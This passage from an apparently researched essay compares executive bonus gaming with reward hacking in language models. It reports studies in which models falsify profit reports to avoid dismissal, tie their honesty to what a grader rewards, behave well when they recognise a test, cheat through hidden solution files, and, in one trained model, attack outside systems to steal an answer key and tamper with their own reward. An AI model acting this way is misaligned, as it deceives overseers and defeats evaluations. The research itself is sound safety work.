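*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, offers a closer parallel. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from early and late in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy was trained on documents in which graders reward finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leaders demand honesty. The other was trained on documents in which the two preferences are swapped.

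Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to complete the task. The two copies of the late version behaved very differently from each other, while those of the early version behaved similarly, so the late version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. A second test, on falsifying regulatory reports, gave the same result.

This behavior grew during training and concerns what a model admits to an evaluator. Prompts can have a related effect. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) found that, in 3,600 trials with eight models, an instruction to maximize profitability made models 13.9 percentage points less likely to recommend telling the board about a possible safety violation.

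Both studies examine whether a model reveals something, but not when. An agent that reported to a judge repeatedly during a long project would have more opportunity to time its news, as executives do around option grants.

### Results near a favored level

Smoothing requires at least two periods. In most of the training runs described earlier, the model answered separate questions, and a high score on one did not raise the standard for the next. None of those runs showed a model saving good results for later.

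The advice that So and Imas collected does show models aiming for a specific target. A model could close the $30,000 gap exactly by keeping $45,000 of the research program and cutting the rest. When the bonus was at stake, 9.7% of the recommendations to the chief executive were to keep between $40,000 and $50,000, compared with 2.2% when the bonus was safe. This resembles the clustering of company results just above pay goals. The models couldn't smooth results over time, because they had only one period to consider.

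*Survive at All Costs* (2026) describes a simulation that does cover several years. A financial agent had to calculate a company's annual profit and report it to the board, knowing that continued losses would lead to the agent's dismissal. The company made a profit in the first two years and a loss in the next three. The researchers ran four models five times each, and all four sometimes reported a false profit in the loss-making years. Fear of dismissal is also the motive for smoothing in Fudenberg and Tirole's theory. But the agents invented the profit instead of moving it from another year, which is closer to fraud.

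Longer simulations could test for smoothing directly. In *CEO Arena* (2026), language models ran competing companies for 500 simulated days, long enough for several quarterly bonuses. Researchers could give some agents a bonus with a threshold and a cap, give others a linear bonus, and compare the profits they report.

### Whether the cost comes back

Much of Healy's theory depends on accruals reversing while the same manager is still in charge. A model's training episode, by contrast, normally ends when the scorer grades the answer, so problems that arise later do not lower the model's reward.

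Suppose a coding model can fix a fault in two ways. A quick patch always passes today's tests but fails after the next software update. A careful repair has an 80% chance of passing each time. If the reward covers only today's tests, the patch earns 1 and the repair earns 0.8 on average. If the episode continues through the update and the reward covers both sets of tests, the patch still earns 1 but the repair earns 1.6 on average. The longer episode removes the reason to choose the patch, but it also gives the model two scores to trade against each other, which makes profit shifting possible.

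*Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how far ahead a model pursues reward. The Anthropic researchers trained a large model on 80 tasks that they knew it could cheat on. In later simulations, it attacked outside computer systems to steal an answer key and was willing to tamper with its own reward. But it appeared well behaved when there was no clear grader, and the researchers found no evidence that it sought reward beyond the current episode. A model that seeks reward only within the current episode has no reason to accept a low score now in return for a higher one in a later episode.

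The closest human counterpart to a model is therefore an executive about to leave, whose successor will face the reversal. Most studies of thresholds and caps concern executives who expect to stay, so their findings about deferral don't apply well to today's models. Findings about cuts to research spending apply better, because executives, like models, may never face the consequences of those cuts.

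Memory makes an agent somewhat more like a manager. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted opportunities to cheat in text-based games, such as a hidden file containing the solution, so that a program could detect every time a model used one. Three models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier ones. They often took several games to find the file, but once a model had cheated, it almost always cheated again.

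### Knowing the formula

Executives can read their bonus plan in January and organize the year around it, but a model may never see its reward formula. Training can reinforce a habit even if the model has no information about why the habit is rewarded. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that, whenever it encounters difficult tests, adds an instruction to skip them without reasoning about the reward.

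Other models do adjust their answers to what a grader seems to reward. In one test, a late version of a model was asked for a random odd number but answered 4 after a stray block of data suggested that a grader rewarded even ones.

To measure this tendency, Højmark and colleagues again trained two copies of a model on opposite beliefs. In one, the grader prefers a coding style $f$ and another authority, such as the user, prefers the alternative. In the other, the preferences are reversed. The measure is:

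$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate of } f \text{ if the grader prefers } f \; - \; \text{rate of } f \text{ if the grader prefers the alternative}$$

If the first copy uses the style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favor. For o3, the gap tended to grow during reinforcement learning, while the gaps between other authorities stayed near zero. Redwood Research, another safety organization, had trained an open model to cheat on its reward. The trained model's gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The gap changed much less in a second model trained to cheat.

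This difference between executives and models appears to shrink as training continues, at least in the one training run the researchers followed. That matters for held-out measures, because a model that cares about being graded may recognize an honesty test and behave honestly for that reason, even if the score never enters its training. Its good result would then be weak evidence of how it behaves when it thinks nobody is checking.

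Telling a model the purpose of a score can also change the score it gives. *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth* reports that language models rated financial information differently when told the ratings would be used to predict stock returns or earnings. The ratings then predicted better for the period covered by the models' training data, but no better for later data. A judge model told what its scores are for might become less neutral in the same way.

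### Audits, laws and threats

Executives have to consider auditors, regulators and their own reputations. Sarbanes-Oxley seems to have changed which methods of gaming they chose, partly because it made them fear penalties that most of them would never receive. Threats in a prompt have much less effect on models. Roth and colleagues tested five models under three conditions. They told the models simply to win, that they would be rewarded for winning and punished for losing, or that they would be replaced if they lost. The rate of cheating barely changed, and two models cheated less under pressure.

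Direct instructions worked better. Cheating fell in all five models when the prompt told them to follow the rules, and fell further when it explicitly forbade cheating, though it did not stop. So and Imas similarly found that, in four models, a statement that the bonus was a conflict of interest and must not influence the advice reduced the extra cut from 9.7% to 1.9% of the budget. One sentence in a bonus plan seems unlikely to have that effect on the executive who stands to receive the money.

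Seeing a cheat fail does not reliably deter models either. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' work. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 34% of those that saw a cheat an AI reviewer had rejected. A rejection is much milder than a fine or a prison sentence, so this is not a fair test of the kind of deterrence executives face.

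A penalty during training is a better counterpart to law enforcement, and it can work well if the detector is reliable, as the penalty for untranslated text did. Developers also have an advantage over auditors because they can score every answer. But while an executive can be deterred by reading about someone else's trial, a penalty affects a model only if the violation occurs in training and the scorer detects it, unless the model acts on beliefs about the grader.

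### Cheap exploits and wide searches

Most bonus theory assumes that effort is unpleasant, so an agent weighs the reward against the work. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested whether promising models money improves their performance. The researchers gave 23 models eight tasks economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and solving Sudoku puzzles, and repeated each task 20 times. Promising payment for correct answers made no detectable difference. Some tasks left no room for improvement, since every model could add, but average accuracy on Sudoku was only 25%. However, the researchers limited the length of the reasoning, so the models could not have worked much longer even if the promise had affected them.

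In most of the models and games that Roth and colleagues tested, cheating became more common as the games became harder. This fits the idea that an optimizer takes the easier route to the score when honest work gets harder. But the exploit may take a model almost no effort, which would make its situation closer to the earlier example with flat costs, where adding a second measure doubled the waste.

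Training also finds exploits that a manager would be unlikely to discover. An executive who stays for eight years has eight annual bonuses to experiment with, plus whatever they learn from colleagues and consultants. A model that writes 16 answers to each of 12,500 questions produces 200,000 answers in a single pass. If one answer in 10,000 contains a trick that fools the judge, the trick will appear about 20 times. If an answer with the trick earns a full score and the other 15 answers to the same question earn nothing, GRPO gives it an advantage of 3.75, so the next update strongly favors it.

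In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) extend this argument to an agent that finds the best possible strategy for a fixed reward based on outcomes. An agent that knows nothing about its environment is useless but mostly harmless, like a robot with random controls that falls over. An extremely capable agent with a random goal is far more dangerous, because it can bring about the rare outcomes that score well on its goal, and nearly all of those are bad for people. A reward that only approximates the designer's wishes may not prevent this. Under the paper's conditions, a safe reward would need to contain an impractically large amount of information about those wishes.

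The theorem still applies when a formula combines several measures, although each measure may add some of the missing information. It assumes a perfect optimizer and a reward that never changes, whereas real training is imperfect and developers revise their rewards. The theorem is relevant here because a formula can look safe until someone searches hard enough for its weaknesses. Decades of experience with bonus plans show which weaknesses moderately determined people find, and training may find many more.

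### Does incentive theory carry over?

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) that the comparison largely holds. A complete contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every situation. Nobody can write one, because people can't foresee every situation, drafting takes time, and courts can't verify everything that happens. Reward designers face similar limits, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield expect flawed rewards to be routine. They also apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's lesson that strong rewards for measurable tasks can draw effort away from unmeasurable ones. The designer of a self-driving car, for example, might do better to weaken the reward for speed if a strong one would crowd out cooperation with other drivers.

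Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield see an important difference between people and AI systems in how gaps in a contract are filled. Suppose someone pays a worker for each box carried across a room, and a vase later appears in the way. The worker walks around it, although the contract doesn't mention vases, because law, custom and conscience supply the missing term. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over. They conclude that AI systems will need some way to consult such outside norms.

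Today's language models have absorbed many norms from human writing. Bertomeu, Cheynel and colleagues (2026), in *On humans and AI*, asked people and models to act as a finance chief who must decide whether to end a biased reporting policy. Investors already knew about the bias and corrected for it, so ending it might mislead them for a while. The models preferred truthful reporting more strongly than the people did, and ethical guidance affected the models more consistently. But a model can know a norm and still break it. In a simulation, the model that Qi and colleagues trained described an outside company's systems as real and then attacked them.

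Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, is more skeptical about incentives. Performance pay relies on a person's self-interest, which an AI agent may not have. Giving an agent self-interest could create the conflict of interest that the pay was meant to solve. Kolt adds that AI agents often fail because they lack competence, not motivation. The two are harder to separate than Kolt suggests, since the models in the games cheated more when honest success was difficult.

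Kolt's objection applies mainly to offering rewards to an agent that is already trained, and the finding that promising money did not improve performance supports it. A training reward, by contrast, determines which behaviors become more likely, whether or not the model wants anything. Predictions that depend only on this selection should therefore carry over, including that agents neglect unmeasured tasks and that it matters how closely the score matches the true objective. Predictions that rely on dislike of effort or risk need separate evidence. So does the claim that the principal must compensate the agent for wasted effort, since a developer pays only for computing.

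Models can still act as if effort were costly when a game assigns it a cost. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which language models chose how much costly effort to supply under different contracts. From this and related work, it concludes that models change their behavior in response to contracts and to being observed. In such games, the model selects its level of effort as a number, but it has no similar choice when it is promised money for solving a Sudoku.

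### Differences between models

The comparison may hold for some models and not others. Gray Swan tests models for cheating on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. In results published by early December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Among Google's newest models, Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal reports a rate of 62.8% for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

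How often a model cheats also depends on the type of opportunity. Across the 12 models that Roth and colleagues compared, average cheating rates ranged from 8.5% to 28.5%. GPT-5.4-mini never opened the hidden solution file or read its opponent's instructions, but it exploited a programming error in 40% of runs. GLM-5.1 exploited the error in 28% of runs and read its opponent's instructions in 60%.
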